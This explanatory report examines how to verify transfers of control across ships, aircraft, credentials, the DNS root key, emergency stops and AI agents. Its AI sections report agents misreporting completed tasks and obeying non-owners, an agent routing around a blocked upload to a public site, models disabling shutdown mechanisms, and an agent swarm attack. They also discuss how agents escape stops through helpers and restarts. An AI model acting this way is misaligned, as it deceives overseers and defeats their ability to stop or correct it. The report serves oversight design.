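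The ship was surveying a reef off the southern side of Samoa on 5 October 2024 with 75 people aboard. It was heading towards land, and the crew tried to turn it. When it did not respond, they concluded that the thruster controls had failed, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). The ship sped up towards the reef and first struck it at about 18:17, at more than 10 knots. It travelled about another 635 metres, hitting the reef several times, before it stuck. DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss* reports that someone disengaged the autopilot at 18:27 and the crew regained full control of the propulsion. The crew abandoned the ship at 18:46, and it sank the next day.

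gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* counts 12 minutes of confusion. If these ended when the autopilot went off, they began at about 18:15, which left the crew some two minutes to find the cause before the ship first struck. The button was on the same bridge as the thruster controls.

The crew had in effect tested the ship's response and correctly found that it did not respond to their commands, but such a test cannot show why equipment fails to respond. The navy's procedures addressed this by requiring anyone who suspected a thruster failure to check first that the ship was under manual control, but nobody did. *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the court's final findings also covered the ship's course towards land and the failure to follow emergency procedures. According to gCaptain, the court found gaps in the training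 and qualifications of key personnel, and the commanding officer lacked a required endorsement for that type of ship.

The Manawanui is one of the cases in which people believed control had been transferred when it had not. The autopilot was still in control. The published findings mention no signature or log entry for a return to manual control, and no failed attempt to return to it.

The Chief of Navy called the direct cause a series of human errors. The design also deserves attention, because the ship let people move controls that had no effect. Letting a firm movement of the lever switch off the autopilot would have prevented this accident, but an accidental bump could then disengage it in open water. Regulation 157 addresses this risk by setting a minimum force and duration for the steering input that overrides the system. A simpler remedy for a ship would be an alarm that sounds whenever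 someone moves a control while the autopilot is engaged. The autopilot would stay on, and the crew would know why the lever had no effect.

### Ships and aircraft with the crew elsewhere

On a remotely operated ship, an operations centre on shore is a third possible holder of control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the voluntary code took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first-ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected start of a mandatory version.

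Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, the master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not aboard, Marine Link reports. Crew members who manage the ship's operation, on board or ashore, should be able to understand what the automated system is doing, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships*.

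These rules establish who is responsible for the ship, but not who has control of it. A master ashore whose data link fails is still responsible but can no longer steer. If people on the bridge and in the centre can both override the automation, each needs to see which of them has control. On the British ferry that nearly ran aground, people on the same bridge could not tell, and staff in a centre hundreds of kilometres away will have only their screens to go by. National authorities may apply the usual seafarers' training and watchkeeping standards to staff in the centre, which would be useful because those standards already forbid officers to hand over to someone they believe is unfit.

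The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has written new rules for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, including their communication equipment and remote crews. The rules form Part IV of *Annex 6*, which covers aircraft operation, and apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

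AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* explains that a remotely piloted aircraft takes commands from only one station at a time. A long flight may use several stations, some of them in different countries. The one-station rule prevents two pilots from being in control at once, but it does not guarantee that the new station's controls are set correctly, as the Predator crash at Nogales showed. Pilots in different countries cannot see each other's levers, so they have to read out their settings before the switch, and the receiving pilot has to test the response while the first is still on the line.

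### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files. Many wait for a person to approve such steps, which gives the person formal control. But the person can approve a step with one key press, without checking it.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, an AI company whose agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on developers' computers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also reduced the number of requests they saw. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

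A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. To find out how closely reviewers read, someone has to insert a request that should be rejected, as the shift manager at River Bend did with his yellow placard.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

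The company also gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands testers had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
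|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they should have caught about 16 if their lapses had been independent of auto mode's. Perhaps they caught fewer because the commands that auto mode missed also looked harmless to people.

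These results support a change that benefits Anthropic, which made auto mode the default for many customers a week after publishing them. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and people protecting a company's live database may read more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

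### When is an approval control, and when is it a signature?

An approval gives a person control only if the agent's actions depend on the answer and the person is able to give a good one, and both conditions can be tested.

| What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The agent waits | Leave a request unanswered and check that nothing happens |
| A refusal works | Refuse a harmless step and see whether the agent gets the same result another way |
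| The person understands the effect | Have the person say what the command will change before approving it |
| The person is reading | Insert a request that looks dangerous but can do no harm, and count the approvals |
| The agent does what the person approved | Compare the approved command with the computer's own log of what ran |

The test of refusal matters because agents look for alternatives when an action fails. In a case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Someone who had approved the upload would not knowingly have approved the public site, but could easily have clicked through a request that looked like the first.

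If people cannot meet these conditions, approval mainly determines who gets the blame. In the terms of Flemisch and colleagues, the developer who clicked yes has more responsibility than ability. He is answerable for a command that he was allowed to stop but, after 60 requests in an afternoon, could not realistically judge.

### Fewer requests, and better ones

Cutting the number of requests should help, since the testers did worse as they answered more of them. But it would not be enough, because even early in a session about five in six testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

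The kind of question seems to matter too. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users see it at a point where they have to think about the work anyway. The 39% suggests that users read plans, but it does not measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another approach. An approved plan can also go out of date, as did the steering tests that the crew of the BBC Africa completed before leaving the terminal. The agent should ask again before doing anything the plan did not mention.

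Individual approval is best suited to actions that nobody can undo and actions that affect people outside the task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches out of it when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, and reads each review himself. A request for individual approval should state the effect ("delete 4,312 customer records") as well as the command, and could require the person to type the name of the database. Because typing takes a few seconds, people would tolerate this step twice a day but not 200 times.

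A serious objection to letting software choose the requests that people review is that no person will see what it wrongly allows. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%, and Anthropic built both the agent and the check, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that such a review is worth little if it is just one more prompt in a long series. The review would have to be a separate task, preferably for a colleague who has not been watching the agent all day.

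Auto mode also has an equivalent of a transition demand. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each step. The user may have been away for hours and takes over just after the agent has repeatedly tried something risky. Unlike a car on a motorway, the agent can usually wait more than ten seconds for an answer. It can therefore first show what it tried, what the software blocked and what it proposes to do next, and ask the user to choose between the options, so that the user has to at least read them.

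## How can a transfer of permissions and credentials be verified?

Nobody can see how many copies of a password exist, whereas a ferry has a fixed number of control stations, all visible from the bridge. If the operator of a water company's pumps moves to another job and gives her successor the password for the control system, both of them know it, so the successor has gained control without the old operator losing it.

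To transfer permissions, people must grant access to the receiver and revoke the giver's access. They can record either step even if it has not taken effect.

| | Revocation took effect | Revocation only recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Grant took effect** | The transfer is complete | Two in control |
| **Grant only recorded** | Nobody in control | The old holder is still in control |

When a grant of access fails, the successor usually reports it quickly because they can't log in. A failed revocation can go unnoticed for years unless someone tests the old access, because the successor can work, the old operator has moved on, and the pumps run normally.

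If the administrator revokes the old operator's access before granting the new operator's, nobody can command the pumps until the grant works. Granting first lets both operators command the pumps for a short time, which is usually the smaller risk for equipment that must keep running. If the company suspects the old operator of sabotage, it should revoke first and accept the gap.

### How old access survives

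Many systems give a user an access token at login. The token is a short signed text that contains the user's identity, the user's permissions and the token's expiry time. A pump server can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the login service, so it keeps working when that service is down. However, it also accepts a revoked token until the token expires.

| Time | Event | Can the old operator command the pumps? |
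|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | The login service issues her a token that lasts 60 minutes | Yes |
| 14:00 | The administrator marks her access as revoked, and the login service stops issuing her tokens | Yes |
| 14:01 | A manager looks at the permissions database and sees "revoked" | Yes |
| 14:55 | The token expires | No |

After a revocation, access continues for the token's lifetime minus its age, so a 60-minute token that is 5 minutes old works for another 55 minutes. If revocations come at random moments in a token's life, the average remaining access is 30 minutes.

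With five-minute tokens, the old operator could keep acting for at most five minutes. But every program would have to renew its token 12 times as often, and a failure of the login service would lock everyone out within five minutes. The pump server could instead check each command with the login service. Revocation would then take effect at once, but the pumps would depend on a second system that might be unreachable in an emergency.

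The old operator loses access at 14:55 only if she has no credential other than the access token. Some login services also issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens over days or weeks. If the revocation does not cover the refresh token, the old operator's program can get a new one-hour access token at 14:54, and another an hour later.

Access can also survive in other ways:

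| What survives | Why the old holder can still act | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied key | A key in a script or a backup works for anyone who has it | Making every system refuse that key |
| Shared account | Removing a name from the list of users does not change the password that person remembers | A new password, or preferably separate accounts |
| Cached permission | A server stores the answer "allowed" and reuses it | Clearing the stored answer or waiting for it to expire |
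| Open session | The system checked the permission at login and does not check again | Closing the session on the server |

### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent. If everyone forgets to carry out a revocation, the lease still ends eventually. An access token is a lease if the holder cannot renew it after the revocation.

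Before granting control to someone else, the issuer has to be sure that the old lease has ended. If the lease expires by the clock on the holder's own computer, and that clock may be two minutes slow, a lease that ends at 15:00 may last until 15:02, so the next lease should not start before then.

Even with perfect clocks, a command can arrive late. Station A sends "open the valve" two seconds before its lease ends, and the network delivers the message 20 seconds later, when station B has control. A fencing token prevents this. It is a number that rises with every grant, and it works as follows:

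1. The issuer grants control to A with the number 7.
2. A's lease ends, and the issuer grants control to B with the number 8.
3. B sends the valve a command with the number 8. The valve's controller carries it out and stores 8 as the highest number it has received.
4. A's delayed command arrives with the number 7. The controller refuses it because 7 is lower than 8.

The issuer has to sign the numbers, or A could write 9 on its command. The controller cannot reject A's commands until it has received the number 8, so a command from A that arrives between the second and third steps still opens the valve. B should therefore immediately send every controller a harmless command, which both tests the response and completes the revocation. If B controls 12 valves and tests only 11, the twelfth will still accept commands from A.

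### Making the receiver accept

In some systems, ownership of an account or a program passes as soon as the current owner enters the new owner's name or address. One wrong character can leave nobody in control. This is especially serious on a blockchain, where there may be no administrator who can reverse the mistake. OpenZeppelin, whose code many programs on the Ethereum blockchain reuse, offers a two-step transfer in which the owner names a successor but remains the owner until the successor accepts with their own key.

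The acceptance is like a pilot's "I have control", but the receiver needs a working key to give it. A lost message leaves the old holder in control, as with the drone, so the coordinated attack problem can delay the transfer but cannot leave the account without an owner.

Before relying on a new key, a system can also require proof that the receiver holds it. The system sends the receiver a random number, the receiver's computer signs the number with the new key, and the system checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old signature. However, the check cannot show that the receiver has the only copy of the new key or that the old key has stopped working.

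### Testing the old credential

For credentials, the response test checks that the new one works, and the release test checks that every system rejects the old one. Both tests have to cover every place the credential can be used. A successful login shows only that the login page accepts the successor, so the successor should also send each pump a small, harmless command.

The release test has to use access that existed before the revocation. If the administrator only tries the old password at 14:01, the login page may reject it even though the old token will work for another 54 minutes. The administrator can instead set up a test account with the same permissions, log in with it beforehand, revoke it together with the old operator's account and then try its token. This avoids asking the old operator for her password. A test account cannot reveal a key that she copied into a script three years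 ago, so the administrator also has to search the server logs for programs that still use her credentials.

A refusal may also mean that the server is down. Trying the new credential at the same server immediately afterwards rules this out.

The more systems a credential works on, the more likely it is that revocation will fail on at least one of them. If revocation has an independent 1% chance of failing on each system, and a credential works on 20 systems, the chance that at least one still accepts it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An administrator who tests only one system will probably miss the failure. Failures on systems that nobody has listed are even harder to find.

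### The root key: a plan overruled by measurement

In 2017, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, had to transfer authority from one key to another on computers around the world that it did not run and could not log in to. These computers, called resolvers, look up the addresses that belong to names such as example.com. Many check digital signatures to make sure nobody has altered the answers. These checks all depend on one key, the root key signing key, and each resolver that performs them stores a copy of its public part. If that resolver lacks the current key, it cannot verify the answers, and its users cannot reach websites by name.

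ICANN controlled both the old and the new key, so resolvers could safely accept both for a while. It planned to publish the new key, wait for resolvers to adopt it, start signing with it, and revoke the old key months later. Most resolver software could adopt the new key automatically after seeing it, with a valid signature from the old key, for 30 days. This delay is meant to prevent someone who has stolen the old key from installing a new one immediately. The planning team relied on this mechanism and expected few resolvers to miss the change, according to *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019).

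Nobody had used the mechanism for a real change of the root key, and at first there was no way to tell whether it had worked. In 2015, an engineer at Verisign, which maintains the root zone, began designing a way for resolvers to report which keys they trusted. He expected it to come too late for the change on 11 October 2017, but one widely used program already included it. By September, reports were arriving from about 1,300 addresses a day.

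Most of these resolvers adopted the new key in the two days after the 30-day wait ended, but 6 to 8% still reported only the old one, and that share stopped falling. According to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), they would have been unable to look up any name on the planned day. ICANN postponed the change on 27 September, two weeks before it was due. The delay did little harm, since there was no urgent security reason to replace the key.

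The measurements were harder to interpret than they seemed. In early 2018 the share of addresses that reported only the old key rose instead of falling. Müller's team compared the reports with other traffic from the same addresses and traced many of them to one provider of VPN software, which routes people's internet traffic through another network. The provider's app contained its own small resolver and a file with only the old key, so one outdated app on many people's devices could look like many neglected resolvers. The provider issued updates, and the share returned to about 8% by the middle of the year.

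ICANN later went ahead even though the percentage was roughly the same as when it had stopped. By then, researchers had estimated that few users depended on the resolvers included in that percentage. The 2017 figure was a good reason to investigate, but it counted addresses, so ICANN could not tell from it how many people would lose service.

The change took place on 11 October 2018. Resolvers could store the old signed list of keys for up to 48 hours, and one large European internet provider fetched it just before the change to see how others fared first. After 48 hours, 99.5% of the measurement points returned the new key's signatures.

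Müller and colleagues monitored 35,719 resolvers and found 359 whose behaviour suggested problems with the change. Of these, 218 recovered within an hour, 138 took longer, and three had not recovered when the measurements ended. The change also probably caused an outage at the Irish provider EIR. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) described the disruption as minimal, and the independent measurements largely support that description as far as users are concerned.

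Revocation has been slower and is, strictly speaking, still incomplete. ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, but *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had it in 2026. The danger is small because ICANN deleted the private half of the key from its secure hardware in 2019. Unless a copy survives, nobody can use the old key to make new signatures for those resolvers to accept. Destroying a credential is a useful second safeguard when its owner cannot reach every system that trusts it.

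### The second change, in October 2026

ICANN replaced the root key again on 11 October 2026. It had published the new key in January 2025, so resolvers had 21 months to adopt it, compared with three months in the original plan for 2017. More than 95% of reporting resolvers had the new key after about 500 days.

Four days after the change, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* gives two examples from user forums. An administrator reported that older mail servers could no longer look up signed names and that emails were stuck. Another user found that a router's built-in software contained only the old key. These reports are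 too few to estimate a failure rate.

Domain Brief also queried Google's public resolver on the morning after the change and received a cached answer with the old key's signature, which was still valid. Someone who tested only that resolver could have concluded that the change had not happened.

So far, only the grant is complete. JPRS gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key, and IANA's official schedule, *Root KSK Ceremonies*, lists the key's deletion for 29 April 2027.

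### Permissions for AI agents

People often give an AI agent their own password or key, because that is the quickest way to get it working. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against this in August 2026. According to the Japanese trade press article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (@IT), NIST was concerned that nobody can then easily tell whether the person or the agent acted. Revoking the agent's access also means changing the password, which cuts off every other program that relies on it.

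NIST also warned about long-lived keys, which can end up readable in configuration files and logs. An agent may find such a key and use it to gain access that nobody meant to give it. An auditor would find no record of a grant for this transfer.

The alternative is to give each agent its own identity and limited permission to act on a person's behalf. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys and handle delegated authority. One candidate in the paper is SCIM, an existing standard for creating and removing identities across many systems. SCIM could notify these systems that an agent's identity is no longer valid, but it does not control access, so each system would still have to refuse the tokens the agent already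 holds.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it in October with ten design principles. The principles call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and for records that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

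Much of the technical work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its DPoP standard ties a token to a key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. The WIMSE group works on identities for programs that communicate across different systems. When a request passes through a chain of programs, Transaction Tokens are meant to carry information about who authorised it. These mechanisms help establish which agent is acting and for whom, but an organisation still has to test whether revocation works.

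Delegation can also lengthen the delay before a revocation takes effect. Suppose the token in the pump example belongs to an agent and expires at 14:55. At 14:50 the agent starts a helper agent and obtains a new 60-minute token for it. The helper can act until 15:50, almost two hours after the administrator revoked the first agent's access. If the helper starts another helper, the delay grows again. A rule that no delegated token may outlast the token it came from prevents this. An administrator can test the rule by delegating a harmless permission, revoking the original and trying the helper's token after the first agent's token has expired.

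An agent can also have access that an organisation believes it lacks. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) describes some tests in 2026 in which AI systems could reach the live internet, although the tests' design assumed they were offline. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to verify containment before agents resume work after an incident. The same check makes sense before the first run. Staff can try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the connection fails, instead of relying on a network diagram.

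### When an agent reports that it has finished

Companies can also ask an agent to transfer permissions. If the agent replies that it has moved the files to the new owner and removed the old owner, that reply is a handover record written by the party that did the work.

Records of a transfer can be false. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. Some agents also followed instructions from people who were not their owners. The study shows that false completion reports occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because it was exploratory and describes eleven selected cases, some of which arose because researchers were trying to cause trouble.

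Some tests of agents check the result of a task rather than rely on the agent's claim of success. In τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent that tells a customer it has cancelled an order fails if the order is still active.

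Yao and colleagues also measured whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of eight attempts succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A company that hands over permissions every week needs to know the chance of repeated success, because one missed revocation is enough to leave someone with access.

A comparison of final states can miss what happened during the transfer. An agent might give itself wide permissions to finish the job faster, then remove them at the end. The final database would look right, so an auditor would need the log of changes as well. The comparison would also miss the copying of confidential data, because copying leaves the database unchanged.

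Revocations are also difficult to verify because the database may record a revocation that has not taken effect. In the pump example, the permissions database was correct at 14:01, but the old operator could still command the pumps for 54 minutes. A test that scored the final state of the database would have passed the agent that made the change. To detect this failure, the test would have to send the pump server a harmless command with the old token and pass the agent only if the server refused it.

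## How can anyone verify who is able to shut a system down?

An administrator can try a revoked token on a pump server without disturbing the water supply. Testing whether someone can shut down the whole pumping station is harder, because a successful test leaves the town without water until the pumps restart. Managers therefore have a reason to postpone the test or to test only part of the shutdown.

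People test ordinary control every time they use it. A helmsman who loses the steering finds out the next time he turns the wheel. But an emergency stop may go unused for years, so a broken wire behind the button can go unnoticed. Someone with the right to stop a system can therefore lose the ability to do so and not find out until an emergency. An auditor can't find the failure in the equipment log either, because the log contains no stops to compare with the paperwork.

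### A stop button with nothing behind it

A technician programs a robot arm with a teaching pendant, a wired control unit that usually has its own red emergency stop button. While the pendant is plugged in, pressing the button breaks the robot's stop circuit. When the technician unplugs it, something else has to close that circuit for the robot to run. The button on the unplugged pendant still clicks and locks down when someone presses it, but the robot keeps moving. A wireless control unit can be just as useless if its battery is flat or it controls a different machine.

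The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, has addressed confusion between active and inactive stop buttons for decades. The 1996 edition only advised taking care where workers can disconnect a device (ISO, 1996). The 2015 edition requires a measure to prevent the confusion and has separate clauses on portable control stations and on resetting wireless ones after a stop (ISO, 2015).

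One permitted measure is a stop button that lights up red only while it is active. But another standard, IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines, requires an active stop button to stay red whether or not its light is on. If the red comes only from a lamp, a failed lamp makes a working button look inactive. IFA's *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from a German workplace safety institute, therefore treats the lamp as a safety function that the machine must monitor.

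| Fault | What a worker may do | Monitoring of a fixed button | Monitoring of a hand-held unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on but the button is inactive | Press it with no effect | As reliable as the stop function itself | As reliable as the stop function itself |
| The lamp is off but the button is active | Leave it alone and look for another | As reliable as the stop function itself | May be one level lower, but at least Performance Level c |

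Performance Levels rank the reliability of safety functions from a (lowest) to e (highest). A European guidance sheet calls the second fault a minor hazard. IFA accepts that classification only for hand-held units. These units are mainly for an operator who knows them, and they should supplement fixed buttons on the machine. In all four cases, a machine that detects a lamp fault must trigger the emergency stop. The fault is then noticed immediately, which is much better than waiting for a test.

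People must also be able to see the light, which was a problem on the Radisson. IFA wants a lit button to be as visible as an ordinary red one in direct sunlight, from up to 5 metres away on a fixed station and 1 metre on a hand-held unit. The lamp should stay bright enough for 20 years of operation, or the machine must monitor its brightness. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), a new edition of the standard for the buttons, adds an annex on illuminated ones.

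However, a bystander may not know what the light means. A contributor to Hoist Magazine points out that an untrained person who sees an accident developing could waste time pressing buttons on an inactive controller or one for another machine. He argues that anyone in the area should be able to use an emergency stop easily and safely. Some people object that only the operator should be able to stop certain machines, because stopping them can be dangerous. That may justify restricting a particular stop, but not leaving an inactive red button within reach. A factory can lock unplugged pendants in a cupboard and fit the machine itself with a stop button that cannot be unplugged.

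### When operators have to leave a reactor's control room

If smoke drives the operators of a nuclear plant out of the main control room, they need to shut down the reactor and keep it cool from somewhere else. American plants have a remote shutdown panel for this. The handover to it usually goes as follows:

1. Before leaving, the operators insert the control rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so the plant still needs pumps and valves to cool it.
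2. They walk to the panel, and some may go to switches beside individual pumps.
3. They turn transfer switches, which disconnect equipment from the control room and connect it to the panel.
4. They read the panel's instruments and operate the equipment from there.

The disconnection matters because burning cables can short-circuit and send commands that nobody gave. A working transfer switch blocks the control room's commands, including accidental ones. It also creates a risk of unintended transfer, since anyone who turned the switches during normal operation would take control of equipment away from the operators. Plants typically guard against this with locks and an alarm in the control room.

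The instruments are easier to test than the switches, because staff can compare readings without changing anything. A specification for the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, published by the NRC, requires a monthly check and a quarterly calibration of the panel's reactor pressure gauge. For the switches, the NRC's standard specifications call for a test about every 18 months to verify that each required control circuit and transfer switch works. Operating equipment from the panel at full power could upset the reactor, so staff may do a continuity check, which shows that current can flow through the circuit, instead of running the pumps from the panel.

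An auditor also has to know which switches the test should cover. The standard specifications once listed the required instruments and controls in a table. *Eliminate the Remote Shutdown System Table of Instrumentation and Controls*, from the industry group TSTF, proposed moving that list to each plant's own documents. This makes the list easier for the plant to correct but harder for an outsider to check for missing switches.

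A transfer switch can pass a continuity check and still fail in a fire. In 1985 the NRC warned plants about a fault its inspectors had found at Wolf Creek in Kansas, where some circuits used the same fuses before and after the transfer. A fire in the control room could blow those fuses before anyone reached the transfer switches, and nobody could then operate the equipment from either location until someone replaced the fuses. A continuity check done with every fuse intact would not have revealed this fault. The remedy was a second set of fuses for the circuits used after the transfer.

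### How often should someone test a stop?

Suppose that hidden failures disable a stop at an average rate of r per year, and that staff test it every T years and repair it at once if it fails. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. For small values of r × T, this gives:

share of time the stop is unavailable ≈ r × T ÷ 2

With r = 0.1, or one hidden failure in ten years, the results are:

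| Time between tests | Share of time the stop is unavailable |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 18 months | 7.5% |
| 24 months | 10% |

These are averages. The risk is close to zero just after a test and rises to about twice the average just before the next one. The NRC let one New Jersey plant lengthen certain test intervals from 18 to 24 months, according to NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station*. A fault that only such a test can reveal therefore stays hidden a third longer on average.

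More frequent testing is not always better, because a test may put the stop out of action while it lasts. If each test blocks the stop for h years, the total becomes:

r × T ÷ 2 + h ÷ T

The total is lowest when T is the square root of 2h ÷ r. If a test takes four hours and r is 0.1, the best interval is about 35 days, and the stop is unavailable about 1% of the time. Daily four-hour tests would make it unavailable 17% of the time.

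Staff can also leave the stop disabled after a test, as they may have done with the feedwater valves at Three Mile Island. If this happens after one test in 100, and only the next test reveals it, the stop is unavailable for an additional 1% of the time, however often it is tested. Having a second person check the stop after each test would reduce that figure.

The failure rate is hard to establish. A stop that has passed 20 yearly tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.15 per year, by the same reasoning as for an audit sample with no false handovers. Twenty years without a failure therefore does not rule out the rate used in the table, so it does not show that yearly tests are unnecessary.

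### What partial tests leave unproven

Many plants often test part of a shutdown but rarely test all of it. For example, they may close a large shut-off valve a tenth of the way and reopen it while the process runs. This shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it can close completely or hold back the full pressure. Similarly, pressing the emergency stop on an idle machine tests the button and the wiring, but not whether the brakes can stop a moving load.

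Let c be the share of hidden failures that a partial test would find. If partial tests come every t years and full tests every T years, the stop is unavailable for about this share of the time:

(r ÷ 2) × (c × t + (1 − c) × T)

With r = 0.1, a monthly partial test that finds 70% of failures, and a yearly full test, the result is about 1.8%, compared with 5% for a yearly full test alone. Most of the 1.8% comes from failures that the partial test cannot find, so running the partial test weekly instead of monthly would hardly help.

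Without full tests, those failures accumulate. After ten years, the chance that the stop has at least one of them is about 26%, even if it has passed all 120 monthly tests. The best time for a full test is when the operation has to stop anyway. When a plant is about to close for maintenance, its operators can shut it down from the remote panel instead of the control room, if they and the regulator agree that it is safe.

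### Three parts of stopping an AI system

A company that runs AI agents on its own and other firms' servers can't stop them all by switching off one machine. The person authorized to order a shutdown may not be the person able to carry it out, and possibly neither knows whether everything has stopped.

| What a stop needs | What can be missing | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The right to order it | At 3 a.m. nobody on duty is allowed to decide | Hold an unannounced drill and time the decision |
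| Credentials to carry it out | The engineer's permission has expired, or depends on the system that has to stop | Have that engineer stop a harmless agent |
| Evidence that everything has ended | A helper agent, a scheduled job or another copy carries on | Check for activity in records that the agents cannot change |

Companies may require two people to approve a stop, to prevent sabotage or an expensive mistake. This makes a necessary stop less likely. If two managers are each reachable 90% of the time, independently, a rule that requires both to approve works 81% of the time, while a rule that requires only one works 99%. It is usually safer to let one person stop the system and require two to restart it.

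The credentials have to work when much else has failed. If an agent has overloaded the login service that an engineer's stop command passes through, the engineer has the same problem as the operators at Wolf Creek, whose remote controls depended on fuses in the damaged circuits. A separate route, such as a call to the company that runs the servers, needs its own test, and staff there have to know whose order to accept.

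The hardest part is verifying that everything has ended. Software that keeps services running often restarts stopped programs, so a killed agent can be back within seconds. The agent may also have started helpers, scheduled a job for midnight or sent work to an outside service. The engineer should therefore block new copies from starting, then end the running ones and revoke their credentials, and finally check for anything left. If the stop fails on one copy in 1,000, a company with 1,000 copies will have one still running on average, and that copy could undo the stop if it can start new ones.

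The list of copies must come from sources other than the agents themselves, such as the server company's list of running machines, network traffic and the use of computing power. A list from the agents would be weak evidence, just as a nuclear operator's own log is weak evidence that he visited a room. The observation has to last longer than the longest timer that an agent could have set, because ten minutes without activity do not rule out a job scheduled for midnight.

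In July 2026 a swarm of agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organisation investigated afterwards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident. During an attack, nobody would have six days to establish which agents were still running.

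Stopping a system can also do damage. An agent halted while moving customer records may leave them split between two databases. Engineers can rehearse the stop on a replica, where a mistake does little harm, but the live system may have copies, permissions or outside connections that the replica lacks. Stopping one group of live agents at a time tests more of these, but does not show that all the groups could be stopped at once.

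In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some AI models altered or disabled the mechanism that was about to shut them down, sometimes despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency to avoid shutdown or only how the models handle conflicting instructions in artificial tasks. Either way, an agent that can edit the program meant to stop it has some of the shutdown authority itself. A test of the shutdown mechanism should first check whether the agent can change it.

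### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

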